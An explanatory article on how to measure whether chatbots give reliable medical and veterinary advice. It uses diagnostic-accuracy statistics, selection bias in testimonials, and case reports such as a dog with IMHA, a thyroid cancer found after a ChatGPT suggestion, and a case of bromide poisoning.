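# Testing whether chatbots give reliable medical and veterinary advice

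## What it means for health advice to be reliable

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of writing until it can produce text of its own. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A user can type a question about a rash, a lab result or a limping dog in ordinary language and get an answer in the same style.

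Medical researchers judge a test for disease, such as a blood test or scan, by taking many cases, establishing the truth about each one independently of the test, and counting how often the test is right, how often it misses a disease, and how often it reports one that isn't there. This is stricter than relying on the stories people usually tell when they vouch for a chatbot's answers, often about an illness it named after doctors had missed it. The same method works on a chatbot once the testers have settled what job it is doing.

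### How many people ask

About half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In a later Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 34% said they turn to a chatbot for at least one of eight listed health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

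OpenAI's own counts are much larger because they cover the world. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare in January. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million a week by July, though "health-related" there includes people planning a healthier routine as well as people with chest pain.

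Often the person asking is not the patient. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week in October about somebody else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). Pet owners are always in that position. In the UK, 10% of them seek advice from AI, and 62% of that group use it to check symptoms, according to the animal-welfare charity RSPCA's yearly survey, *Animal Kindness Index 2026* (2026). Vets are still the main source, at 64%. Petfood Industry's *Survey* reported a far higher figure for AI use, 43%, from an American poll of 2,000 pet owners. But that poll counted anyone who had used AI for information on a pet's health or nutrition, and a pet-food company commissioned it, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries.

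Among the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, not accuracy, since someone who got a wrong answer and recovered anyway could honestly call it helpful.

### Three kinds of advice

People who ask a chatbot about health usually want to know the likely condition, how soon to get help, or what treatment to use. These three kinds of advice need different tests.

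Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of US adults have used a chatbot to work out what is causing symptoms. To test whether a chatbot names the right condition, researchers need cases with a known cause, established by biopsy, for example, or by following the patient until the illness became obvious. They then compare the chatbot's suggestion with that cause. Chatbots tend to suggest several possible causes, so researchers also have to decide whether to count a response as correct when the right cause is listed fourth.

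Fifteen per cent have used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. Researchers call advice on how urgently a patient needs care "triage advice", and some call it "disposition". It has several levels, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The advice can be wrong by recommending less urgent care than the case calls for (under-triage) or more (over-triage). No laboratory test measures urgency, so the right answer generally comes from doctors' judgement.

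A chatbot can recognize what is wrong with a patient and still give bad advice about how urgently to seek care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health version of its chatbot. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the chatbot's explanation identified early warning signs of respiratory failure, but it advised waiting. A chatbot can also get the diagnosis wrong and still give the right advice, for example if it suggests a heart attack and tells a patient who has a clot in the lung to call an ambulance.

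Chatbots are also asked about treatment, by 22% of US adults, and answering may not require them to detect a condition. Treatment advice should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than they otherwise would have. It can fail that test by recommending the wrong drug, the right drug at the wrong dose, or a drug that interacts badly with something the patient already takes. "Can I give my dog paracetamol?" is a common enough web search that the RSPCA tracks it. The charity says pets should not have human medicines without a vet's advice, and a chatbot could correctly give the same answer without knowing what is wrong with the dog.

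Methods for evaluating diagnostic tests apply directly when a chatbot names a condition or judges how urgent a case is. They apply to treatment advice only through narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drug is dangerous for a particular patient.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The index test is the test being evaluated, which here is one version of a chatbot with particular settings and a particular way of putting questions to it. The target condition is what the test should detect. It can be a disease, such as diabetes, or a state, such as needing emergency care now. Researchers score the index test against the reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing whether the target condition is present. Older papers call this the gold standard, but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that researchers have moved away from that name because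 it implies an authority that the comparison often lacks. In the ChatGPT Health study, the reference standard was the judgment of three physicians, who used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the right level of urgency for each case. Any mistakes the physicians made could make the count of the chatbot's errors wrong.

Each case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Target condition present | Target condition absent |
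|---|---|---|
| Chatbot flags it | *a* (true positives) | *b* (false positives) |
| Chatbot does not flag it | *c* (false negatives) | *d* (true negatives) |

Everything else comes from this two-by-two table.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) | Share of all those tested who have the condition |
| Sensitivity | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | Share of cases with the condition that the test flags |
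| Specificity | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | Share of cases without the condition that the test does not flag |
| Positive predictive value | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | Probability that a flag is right |
| Negative predictive value | *d* / (*c* + *d*) | Probability that the absence of a flag is right |
| Positive likelihood ratio | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | How many times more often a flag comes up in people with the condition than in people without it |
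| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | The same comparison for the absence of a flag |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right among people already known to have or not have a condition. Someone using a chatbot has its answer and wants to know how likely that answer is to be true. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) makes this point about clinicians, who need predictive values and cannot calculate them from sensitivity and specificity without also knowing the condition's prevalence.

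Likelihood ratios show how much a chatbot's answer should change the estimate given by a condition's prevalence. The prevalence expressed as odds is the number of people with the condition divided by the number without it. Multiplying these odds by the positive likelihood ratio if the chatbot flagged the condition, or by the negative one if it did not, gives the odds that this person has it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so an answer with that ratio carries no information.

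Readers can sometimes convert results published in other forms into this one. According to Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of true emergencies in Ramaswamy's test. Emergency was the top step, so the chatbot flagged the other 48%, which is its sensitivity for emergencies on those written cases. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, but that figure can't be converted into a specificity, because over-triage includes any step above "non-urgent" and only the top step is a false emergency alarm. Calculating specificity requires the counts themselves, which authors often leave out. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that classifies children's breathing sounds, found many tests without enough numbers to rebuild the table.

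### A thousand people with symptoms

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and 20 of them have an emergency. If the chatbot has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for emergencies (all these numbers are invented), it catches 18 of the 20 emergencies and misses 2. Of the 980 people with no emergency, it sends 196 to hospital needlessly and correctly doesn't send the other 784.

So 214 people get the answer "emergency", and 18 of them have an emergency. The chatbot catches nine emergencies in ten, but its "emergency" answers are right only 8.4% of the time.

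The same chatbot might instead serve a different group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom have an emergency. This could happen if a hospital offered the chatbot only to callers a nurse was already worried about.

| | 20 emergencies in 1,000 | 200 emergencies in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 18 | 180 |
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 20 |
| People sent to hospital needlessly | 196 | 160 |
| People correctly not sent | 784 | 640 |
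| Positive predictive value | 18 / 214 = 8.4% | 180 / 340 = 52.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 784 / 786 = 99.7% | 640 / 660 = 97.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 80.2% | 82.0% |

The positive likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, gives the same result. With 20 emergencies, the starting odds are 20 to 980, or about 0.020, and multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 0.092, a probability of 8.4%. With 200 emergencies, the starting odds are 0.25, and multiplying gives odds of 1.125, a probability of 52.9%. A flag from this chatbot is more likely right than wrong only when more than about 18% of the people asking have an emergency.

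Catching more emergencies would barely raise the 8.4% chance that a flag is right. With perfect sensitivity and the same specificity, the chatbot would catch all 20 emergencies but still send 196 people on needless trips, and a flag would be right 9.3% of the time. Raising specificity to 99% while leaving sensitivity at 90% would cut the needless trips to about 10 and make a flag right about 65% of the time. When emergencies are rare, most people are fine, so a small change in specificity affects the result far more than a similar change in sensitivity. Whether catching 18 emergencies justifies 196 needless trips depends on how bad it is to miss one.

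A negative answer from the chatbot is correct 99.7% of the time, but 98% of the people who consulted it had no emergency to begin with. The answer lowers a person's estimated risk of an emergency from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 400, which is useful but a good deal less than "99.7% reliable" suggests.

Overall accuracy, (*a* + *d*) divided by everyone, misleads even more. Imagine a chatbot whose answer is never "emergency", whatever the symptoms. Among the 1,000 people with 20 emergencies it is right about the 980 and wrong about the 20, so it is 98% accurate, while the chatbot that catches 18 of the 20 is 80.2% accurate. The useless one wins by almost 18 points. The reason is that accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence:

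accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

When 2% of cases are emergencies, specificity gets 98% of the weight in overall accuracy, so a chatbot that reassures everybody is 98% accurate even though it misses every emergency. The table shows this failure as a sensitivity of zero. The chatbot's negative likelihood ratio is exactly 1, which means its reassurance doesn't change the probability that a case is an emergency.

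### The chatbot, the people asking and the decision

The example held sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changed, but in practice both vary with the mix of cases. Mount Sinai reports that ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke but struggled when the danger was less obvious. Its sensitivity in any group of users therefore depends on what share of their emergencies are textbook cases.

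Reliability also depends on what users type. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), which gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and the rest used whatever source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people without them. Lin notes that participants often left out information the chatbot needed, and that small changes in wording could produce very different advice.

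All three models are now old. OpenAI reports that its newer models are better at asking for missing context and recognising when someone may need urgent care, so the gap may well have narrowed. But that evidence comes from the company's own evaluations and physicians' testing, and in the trial, simulated patients did not predict how real participants would fail.

Whether health advice is reliable enough depends on the decision it informs as much as on the user. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to state a test's intended use and clinical role, because an accuracy figure means little without them. A chatbot's stated use and actual use can differ. OpenAI describes its health features as "supporting, not replacing" professional care. Yet a Gallup survey from late 2025 found that about 14 million US adults reported skipping a visit to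 a healthcare provider after using AI, and 5% of the pet owners in the RSPCA survey had sought pet-health advice from AI tools to cope with costs. A doctor or vet has a chance to catch a chatbot's mistakes if someone uses it to prepare questions for an appointment, but not if they use it instead of going.

The same answer can be good enough for one decision but not for another. For example, a warning that is right one time in twelve is a decent reason to ring a nurse but a poor reason to call an ambulance. A chatbot's reliability therefore depends on who is using it and what they are deciding.

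## What testimonials and case reports can show

Most public evidence about chatbot health advice consists of single stories. A testimonial is a user's account of a good or bad outcome that the user chose to share. A case report is a clinician's published account of one patient or animal. In the two-by-two table, a story about a correct diagnosis adds one to the true positives, and one about a missed emergency adds one to the false negatives. A single case, however well documented, cannot yield a sensitivity, specificity or predictive value.

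### A dog and a thyroid

In March 2023 a Twitter user who goes by Cooper wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had saved the life of his Border Collie, Sassy. The Decoder's *GPT-4 saves doggo's life* quotes much of his thread. A vet had diagnosed a tick-borne disease and started treatment, and Sassy was improving despite serious anaemia. A few days later she suddenly got much worse, and blood tests showed severe anaemia. Tests for other tick-borne infections came back negative, and the vet had no explanation.

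On the way to a second clinic, Cooper gave GPT-4 a detailed description and several days of blood results. GPT-4 replied that the anaemia could have another cause, and when he asked what else might fit, it listed several possibilities. He narrowed the list himself, using an ultrasound that had ruled out internal bleeding and a test that had ruled out other infections. That left immune-mediated haemolytic anaemia (IMHA), in which the body attacks its own red blood cells. The second clinic confirmed this with tests, and on the right treatment Sassy made "almost a full recovery".

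Vets did check the diagnosis, but the public knows of their tests only through Cooper. The press accounts quote no vet, and they disagree about which one he saw. *GPT-4 Saves Dog's Life*, in Analytics India Magazine, reports that he went back to the first vet.

Cooper's posts don't establish whether the second clinic would have found IMHA without GPT-4. He wrote that both diseases are very common and that IMHA often follows this tick-borne infection, especially in Sassy's breed. A vet looking at a severely anaemic collie with that history, no bleeding and no other infection might well have tested for IMHA anyway, in which case the chatbot changed very little. If the second vet would have missed it too, the chatbot may have saved the dog.

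The other story is about a person and comes from the company that makes the chatbot. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Lauren Bannon, who runs a marketing business, found in February 2024 that her little fingers no longer bent properly. A specialist diagnosed a form of rheumatoid arthritis and prescribed medication, but she doubted the diagnosis. By September she also had severe stomach pain. She asked ChatGPT what mimics rheumatoid arthritis, and it suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, and a test for an antibody called TPO. Her doctor resisted because her other thyroid results were normal, but she insisted, and the result was roughly six times the normal level. A neck scan then revealed two lumps, which a biopsy confirmed were cancer.

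A biopsy is a strong reference standard, so there is little reason to doubt the cancer diagnosis. But ChatGPT never suggested cancer. Bannon's case is a true positive if the target condition is Hashimoto's disease, but a false negative if it is thyroid cancer. Doctors found the tumour because ChatGPT's suggestion of Hashimoto's led them to examine her thyroid. OpenAI also doesn't report whether treating her thyroid helped her fingers or her stomach, so it isn't clear that ChatGPT answered her question.

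Bannon believes that without ChatGPT "the cancer would have spread". She may be right, depending on how fast the tumour was growing and how soon another doctor would have examined her neck. She was still ill and seeing doctors, so one of them might have found it. Her question also invited a list of conditions, of which OpenAI mentions one. Nobody knows how many other people with stiff fingers received the same suggestion, pushed for the same test and learned nothing from it.

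### A salt substitute and a missed warning

Doctors have published cases of harm too. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and he spent three weeks in hospital. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

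The blood test and his recovery make the poisoning about as certain as a diagnosis can be, but ChatGPT's part in it is much less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation and couldn't tell whether he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought that whatever he had read about swapping chloride for bromide probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

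Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) had the chat log and printed part of it in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*. Their patient, a man of 63, had spells of double vision after a heart procedure. The doctor who had performed it called them harmless and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure, hoping the answer would save him the trip. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that in most cases the problem soon passes. He stayed at home for about a day, until a third episode. Hospital doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can come before a stroke. He left two days later without lasting damage.

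The paper's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, but the patient might well have stayed at home without asking it anything. A doctor had already reassured him, he suspected a stroke before he asked, and he had ignored an instruction to get help if the symptoms returned. ChatGPT had also told him to inform his doctor.

### Who posts and who stays silent

People who post about a chatbot are a self-selected group. According to Analytics India Magazine, when Sassy's story spread, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan asked how many people had trusted wrong answers from ChatGPT over a doctor, and added that there "won't be viral threads about those."

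Testimonials don't include the number of people who asked, so they can't show how often a chatbot's advice helps. Suppose one in a million of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week received an answer that saved a life. OpenAI could then choose from 300 true stories every week, even if no one else got a useful answer.

Collecting stories more carefully doesn't reveal how many people used chatbots in total. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, Kim, Parkhouse and Leung (2026) analysed 291 posts from two Reddit communities by people who had used AI for their own or a relative's health. They found a wide range of uses, but they declined to treat their counts as estimates of how common each use is, and they didn't assess whether the AI's information was accurate.

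For medical treatments, researchers have measured how far self-selection can distort testimonials by comparing them with trials. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared Amazon reviews of a book on the Atkins diet with a clinical trial in which participants received the book and met a dietitian. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) reported losing at least 10 kilograms. In the trial, 19 of 71 participants (27%) had lost that much.

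The researchers found a similar gap in every period from 1996 to 2012, which suggests that fake reviews don't explain it, since those should cluster around the release of new editions. Some of the gap probably exists because dieters who gave up early had no six-month result to report. The distortion also affects decisions. When the team showed people two diets, one with ordinary Amazon reviews and one with reviews chosen and edited to match trial results, people tended to choose the one with ordinary reviews.

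Trials are biased too. The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, quoted in Science News' *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective*, calls published trial evidence "already an amalgam of evidence-based medicine and hearsay". Trials with good results are more likely to be published, which should make treatments look better than they are, so the gap between reviews and a treatment's true effect is probably larger than the measured gap between reviews and trials.

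### Counting the stories about two chatbots

An invented example shows how selective posting can distort a comparison between chatbots. Chatbot A gives a right answer to 90% of the people who ask it, and chatbot B to 50%. For both chatbots, 1% of the people who get a right answer post about it, but only 0.1% of those who get a wrong answer do. About 99% of the posts about A and 91% of the posts about B would then describe right answers.

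| | A | B | B with twice the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Right answers | 90,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong answers | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Success stories posted | 900 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failure stories posted | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Successes as a share of stories | 98.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

B is right only half the time, but it has more success stories than A because it has twice as many users. Readers who also look at the failure stories can compare the two chatbots better, because B has ten times as many as A. Even so, B succeeded in 91% of the stories about it.

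The distortion follows a simple rule:

odds of success among posted stories = true odds of success × (posting rate for successes / posting rate for failures)

Here the ratio of posting rates is 10, so B's true odds of 1 to 1 become 10 to 1, and A's 9 to 1 become 90 to 1. Anyone who knew the ratio could divide by it to recover the true odds, but nobody knows it, and it needn't be the same for both chatbots. Suppose B's mistakes are hard to notice because most of its users get better anyway, and only 0.01% of the users it fails post about it. Then B's 100,000 users post 500 successes and 5 failures, or 100 to 1, and B looks better than A even to the careful reader.

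There is some evidence that the ratio does vary. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, De Barra compared reviews of two cholesterol-lowering products, Benecol and CholestOff, with trials of the same kind of product. The trials showed nearly equal falls in cholesterol, about 14 and 13 milligrams per decilitre, but reviewers reported average falls of 45 for Benecol and 30 for CholestOff. He measured change from before treatment to after it in both sources, so that natural improvement and placebo effects would count equally.

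De Barra can only guess why people with poor results keep quiet. They may not want to disclose that they are still ill, or to look like poor judges. An owner whose dog died after they followed a chatbot's advice instead of the vet's would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

De Barra and colleagues illustrate survivorship bias with bloodletting. It was most dangerous to the very sick, so a doctor who thought back over his living patients might find that those he had bled looked healthier than the rest. The same bias is built into chatbot testimonials. Sassy and Bannon both survived, but someone who died after false reassurance can't post about it.

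The same paper contains a proof that silence of this kind can reverse the ranking of two treatments. Let *d*(*x*) be the share of people with outcome *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that someone with that outcome reports it, which rises as outcomes get better. The average outcome that other people hear about is

∫ *x* *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*

The authors prove that for any treatment, there could be another that is worse across the board but has a higher reported average. Suppose improvement scores 1, no change scores 0, and every surviving patient reports. A treatment that helps three-quarters of patients and leaves the rest unchanged averages 0.75. One that helps the same three-quarters and kills the rest averages 1, because the patients who died can't report. A chatbot whose mistakes are fatal could therefore look better than one whose mistakes are only annoying.

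### Memory, timing and checking

People usually write testimonials after they know the outcome. Bannon's story exists in several versions that differ slightly. OpenAI's account quotes ChatGPT's suggestion as "Get your doctor to test your TPO level", and Fox News' *AI has put medicine in 'hyper speed,' Dr. Marc Siegel says* quotes it as "ask your doctor to check your thyroid peroxidase antibody (TPO) levels". Fox News dates the cancer diagnosis to January 2025, while TRT Balkan's *How ChatGPT helped one woman uncover a hidden cancer* reports that doctors confirmed it in October. Journalists may have introduced these differences, and none of them changes the story much, but they suggest that at least one quotation comes from memory. The man with bromide poisoning explained what he had done only as he was recovering from psychosis.

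Knowing the answer also changes which parts of a conversation seem important. The correct suggestion in a list of five stands out once a test has confirmed it, and the other four are easy to forget. Two days after his first thread, Cooper posted what he called a "reproduction" of the whole diagnostic process, which The Tribune quoted in *Man claims ChatGPT saved his dog's life after vet couldn't diagnose problem* (2023). By his description, he stated facts, told GPT-4 which tests had been run, and asked for the most likely option "until getting the complete diagnosis". A person who keeps asking until the right answer appears will always have a success to report. Doctors can make a similar mistake when they look back at a failure. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the visual disturbances could be a stroke, it did raise the possibility, but by then they knew what had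 been wrong. Their patient also had stroke in mind, which many users wouldn't.

Regression to the mean can make a chatbot's advice look effective because people tend to ask for help when symptoms are at their worst. Suppose a dog's itching averages 5 on a ten-point scale and swings between 2 and 8. The owner is most likely to consult a chatbot when it reaches 8, and the following week it will probably be lower whether the chatbot suggested a new shampoo, a new diet or nothing at all. This explains little about Sassy or Bannon, since tests confirmed a serious disease in both and treatment followed. It matters much more for stories about back pain, eczema and upset stomachs, which make up much of what people ask about. Santifort, Gutierrez-Quintana and colleagues (2025) warn in *The value of case reports*, an opinion paper by 14 specialists in veterinary neurology, that patients in their own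 profession's reports may likewise recover in spite of the treatment.

Testimonials also depend on whether anyone checks the chatbot's answer. ChatGPT's suggestion to Bannon became a success because she persuaded her doctor to order a test. Kim and colleagues describe a Reddit user whose story began much as hers did. Several AI systems kept suggesting the same diagnosis, but clinicians thought it too rare and declined to test for it. The diagnosis may have been right or wrong, so the case isn't evidence for or against the chatbots' reliability.

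Selective checking inflates sensitivity in particular, because people often get tested after a chatbot warns them but seldom after it reassures them. Suppose 100 people have a disease and a chatbot flags 60 of them. All 60 get tested, and the tests confirm the disease. Of the 40 it reassured, only 4 get worse quickly enough for a doctor to test them. The records then contain 60 correct warnings and 4 misses, a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 60%. Researchers call this verification bias, and they can sometimes correct for it statistically if they know how people were selected for testing.

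### Stories of harm

All of this applies to harm stories too, though the selection can run the other way. Journals prefer to publish unusual cases. *How to review a case report*, a guide for peer reviewers, ranks novelty as the most important quality of a case, and a scoring system that Santifort and colleagues describe gives points for uniqueness. Early in the twentieth century, bromide may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions, and a single patient would hardly have been worth writing up. Bromide poisoning is now rare, and the recent case also involved a chatbot. No journal would publish a report of a chatbot telling someone with a cold to rest, or telling someone with a sprained ankle to go to hospital.

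Newspapers then choose among the reported cases and simplify them. The doctors wrote that the case shows how AI can "potentially contribute" to harm, and they were uncertain what ChatGPT had told the man. The New York Post's headline, quoted in Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), left out that uncertainty. It began "The dangerous ChatGPT advice that landed a 60-year-old man in the hospital".

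If the posting rates in the example were reversed, and journalists and doctors published 1% of chatbot A's failures and 0.1% of its successes, they would publish 100 failures and 90 successes. Chatbot A would seem to be wrong more often than right, even though it is right for 90% of its users.

Nobody knows how many people have asked a chatbot for a salt substitute and received a sensible answer, or how many have asked about stiff fingers and received a useless one. Anyone who dismisses Bannon's story as an anecdote should also dismiss the bromide case as evidence of how often chatbots do harm.

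### What reporting standards add

Clinicians write case reports to a standard, which gives the reports an advantage over testimonials. *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports* sets out a checklist meant to make reports complete and transparent. According to *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, the checklist has 13 items, and journals that adopt such guidelines seem to publish more complete reports. Santifort and colleagues recommend working from objective records, such as scans and laboratory results, and checking them against other sources, which guards against faulty memory.

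For a chatbot case, the equivalent records would be the full conversation, the model's version and settings, the date, and any advice the patient got elsewhere. In one of the two harm reports, Saenger and colleagues printed the patient's question and much of the reply, so readers can see that ChatGPT told him to inform his doctor and can disagree with the paper's title. Readers can't check the other report, the bromide case, in this way. Bannon's story would be much stronger if OpenAI had published the conversation with her permission.

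Even a complete case report on one patient doesn't show how many other people asked a chatbot, what happened to them, or how this patient would have fared without the chatbot's advice. For some treatments, an "N-of-1" trial, which Santifort and colleagues count as a type of case report, can provide that last comparison by switching a single patient between the treatment and a placebo. Such a trial could show whether a remedy suggested by a chatbot relieves one dog's chronic itching. It couldn't test a diagnosis, which can't be undone and made again without the chatbot.

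### What a single case is good for

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. When the doctors queried ChatGPT 3.5, it named bromide as a replacement for chloride without a health warning, so that model could give such an answer, whatever the patient read. Sassy's story is weaker evidence because it depends on one person's account, but it is still reasonable evidence that a general-purpose chatbot in early 2023 could include the right disease in a list of possible diagnoses when given a dog's blood results.

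Medicine also often discovers harms that nobody thought to look for through case reports. *The clinical case report*, a review of the format, gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects when taken during pregnancy. The medical profession first published its concern in a 1961 letter to the *Lancet*. A chatbot test written in advance would have been very unlikely to include a man trying to eliminate chloride from his diet. Collecting such incidents systematically would find more of them.

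Case reports matter even more in veterinary medicine, because vets treat many species and see few patients with any one rare disease. Santifort and colleagues describe a cat with a rare muscle disorder whose vet used a report published years earlier as a guide, and the cat did well. They concede that this isn't formal evidence. They also cite a study in which about a quarter of the case reports in the *Lancet* led to larger studies. The share is probably lower elsewhere, because the *Lancet* is among the most selective journals in medicine.

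These cases could also lead to larger studies. Researchers could put the stroke patient's question and the doctors' reworded version to a current chatbot a hundred times each and count how often it mentions a stroke. They could also give it the records of several hundred anaemic dogs, some with IMHA and some without, and count how often it lists the disease as a possible cause in each group. If it lists IMHA for nearly every anaemic dog, its correct suggestion about Sassy would have given her owner little information.

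## Turning a claim into a question that can be tested

Both of those studies would work because each has a narrow question. People usually make the broader claim that a chatbot "gives reliable medical advice". No study can test that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify a user or a decision. With those details filled in, a study could show the claim to be wrong.

### Rewriting the claim

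*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) suggests that anyone planning an accuracy study first specify the condition the test should detect, the patients, the setting, and the other tests already in use there. A chatbot study also needs to specify what the user types and which version of the chatbot replies, because the answer depends on both.

A testable claim about chatbot advice on chest pain should specify who is asking. Most people who have chest pain at home don't have a heart problem. Among patients who contact out-of-hours primary care about it, only 1.5 to 3.6% have acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a condition close to one, according to *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*. So the claim should cover adults at home with new chest pain. (For a pet, the owner asks and the animal is the patient.) The claim should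 also narrow "medical advice" to one kind, here whether the person needs care within the hour, and to the decision that follows, which is to go now or wait.

The claim should also specify that users describe their pain in their own words, because the randomised trial of 1,298 people showed that the results depend heavily on who supplies the information.

The question should also specify the product being tested. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis of diagnoses that three chatbots had produced in 2023. It gives the version, dates and settings for GPT-4, but for Google's Bard it gives dates and no version number, because the website didn't provide one. Google has since turned Bard into Gemini, so nobody can now repeat that part of the test.

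The last gap to fill is the alternative that the chatbot is compared with. A sensitivity of 70% may be as good as that of existing tests, as *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* points out. The reference standard, such as six weeks of medical follow-up, usually isn't a realistic alternative. Someone with chest pain on a Sunday night chooses between the chatbot, a telephone advice line, a web search, a relative's opinion and waiting until morning.

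The claim is now that when adults at home with new chest pain describe it in their own words to a named version of a chatbot, its advice on whether to get care within the hour catches as many serious illnesses as the telephone line they would otherwise have called, without sending more people for urgent care unnecessarily. The claim was rewritten so that a test could show it to be false.

Researchers should write the question down before they collect data. Korevaar and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies in which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims. Without such a test, authors can easily present whatever figures they get as good news. Korevaar and colleagues recommend setting the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity in advance, based on what the test will be used for.

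### Replacing, screening and adding

*Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) describes three roles for a new test. The new test can replace an existing test, come before it to decide who needs it, or follow it to improve on its result. The paper calls the second role "triage". The word refers here to the test's position and not to advice about urgency, so a chatbot that only names diseases could be a triage test.

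When people ask a chatbot instead of ringing a nurse, the chatbot replaces the nurse, so a study has to measure both against the same reference standard. Ideally it does this in the same patients, because sensitivity and specificity vary between groups. Korevaar and colleagues expect a replacement to match the old test on both sensitivity and specificity.

Such a study doesn't always need the truth about everyone. Bossuyt and colleagues describe a comparison of two tests for cervical disease in which doctors did the definitive examination only on women who had tested positive on at least one. Nobody knew how many cases both tests had missed, so neither sensitivity could be calculated, but their ratio could, because the unknown total cancels:

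sensitivity of A / sensitivity of B = (cases A found / all cases) / (cases B found / all cases) = cases A found / cases B found

If a chatbot found 27 serious illnesses and the nurses found 30 among the same callers, the chatbot's sensitivity is 90% of the nurses', however many serious illnesses there were in total.

A chatbot acts as a screening test when a health service tells people to try it first and passes on only those it flags. Doctors already use a simple decision aid, the Ottawa ankle rules, to screen patients, and those who test negative skip the X-ray. A screening test can be less accurate than the test that follows it, as long as it misses almost no cases. Korevaar and colleagues think that a sensitivity of 99.9% with a specificity of just 30% could be useful, since it would spare 30% of the people without the condition further testing. The people to check most carefully are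 those the chatbot clears but the nurse would have sent in, because they include every case missed by adding the chatbot.

Lauren Bannon used ChatGPT in the third role, after a specialist had already given her a diagnosis. Testing this role means comparing the doctor alone with the doctor plus the chatbot. Suppose doctors send home 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a serious illness, and a chatbot flags 6 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Investigating the 105 people it flagged would show that it found six serious illnesses the doctors missed and raised 99 false alarms. Testing it on patients who haven't yet seen a doctor wouldn't measure what it adds to a doctor's judgment, because that group still includes the cases a doctor catches easily.

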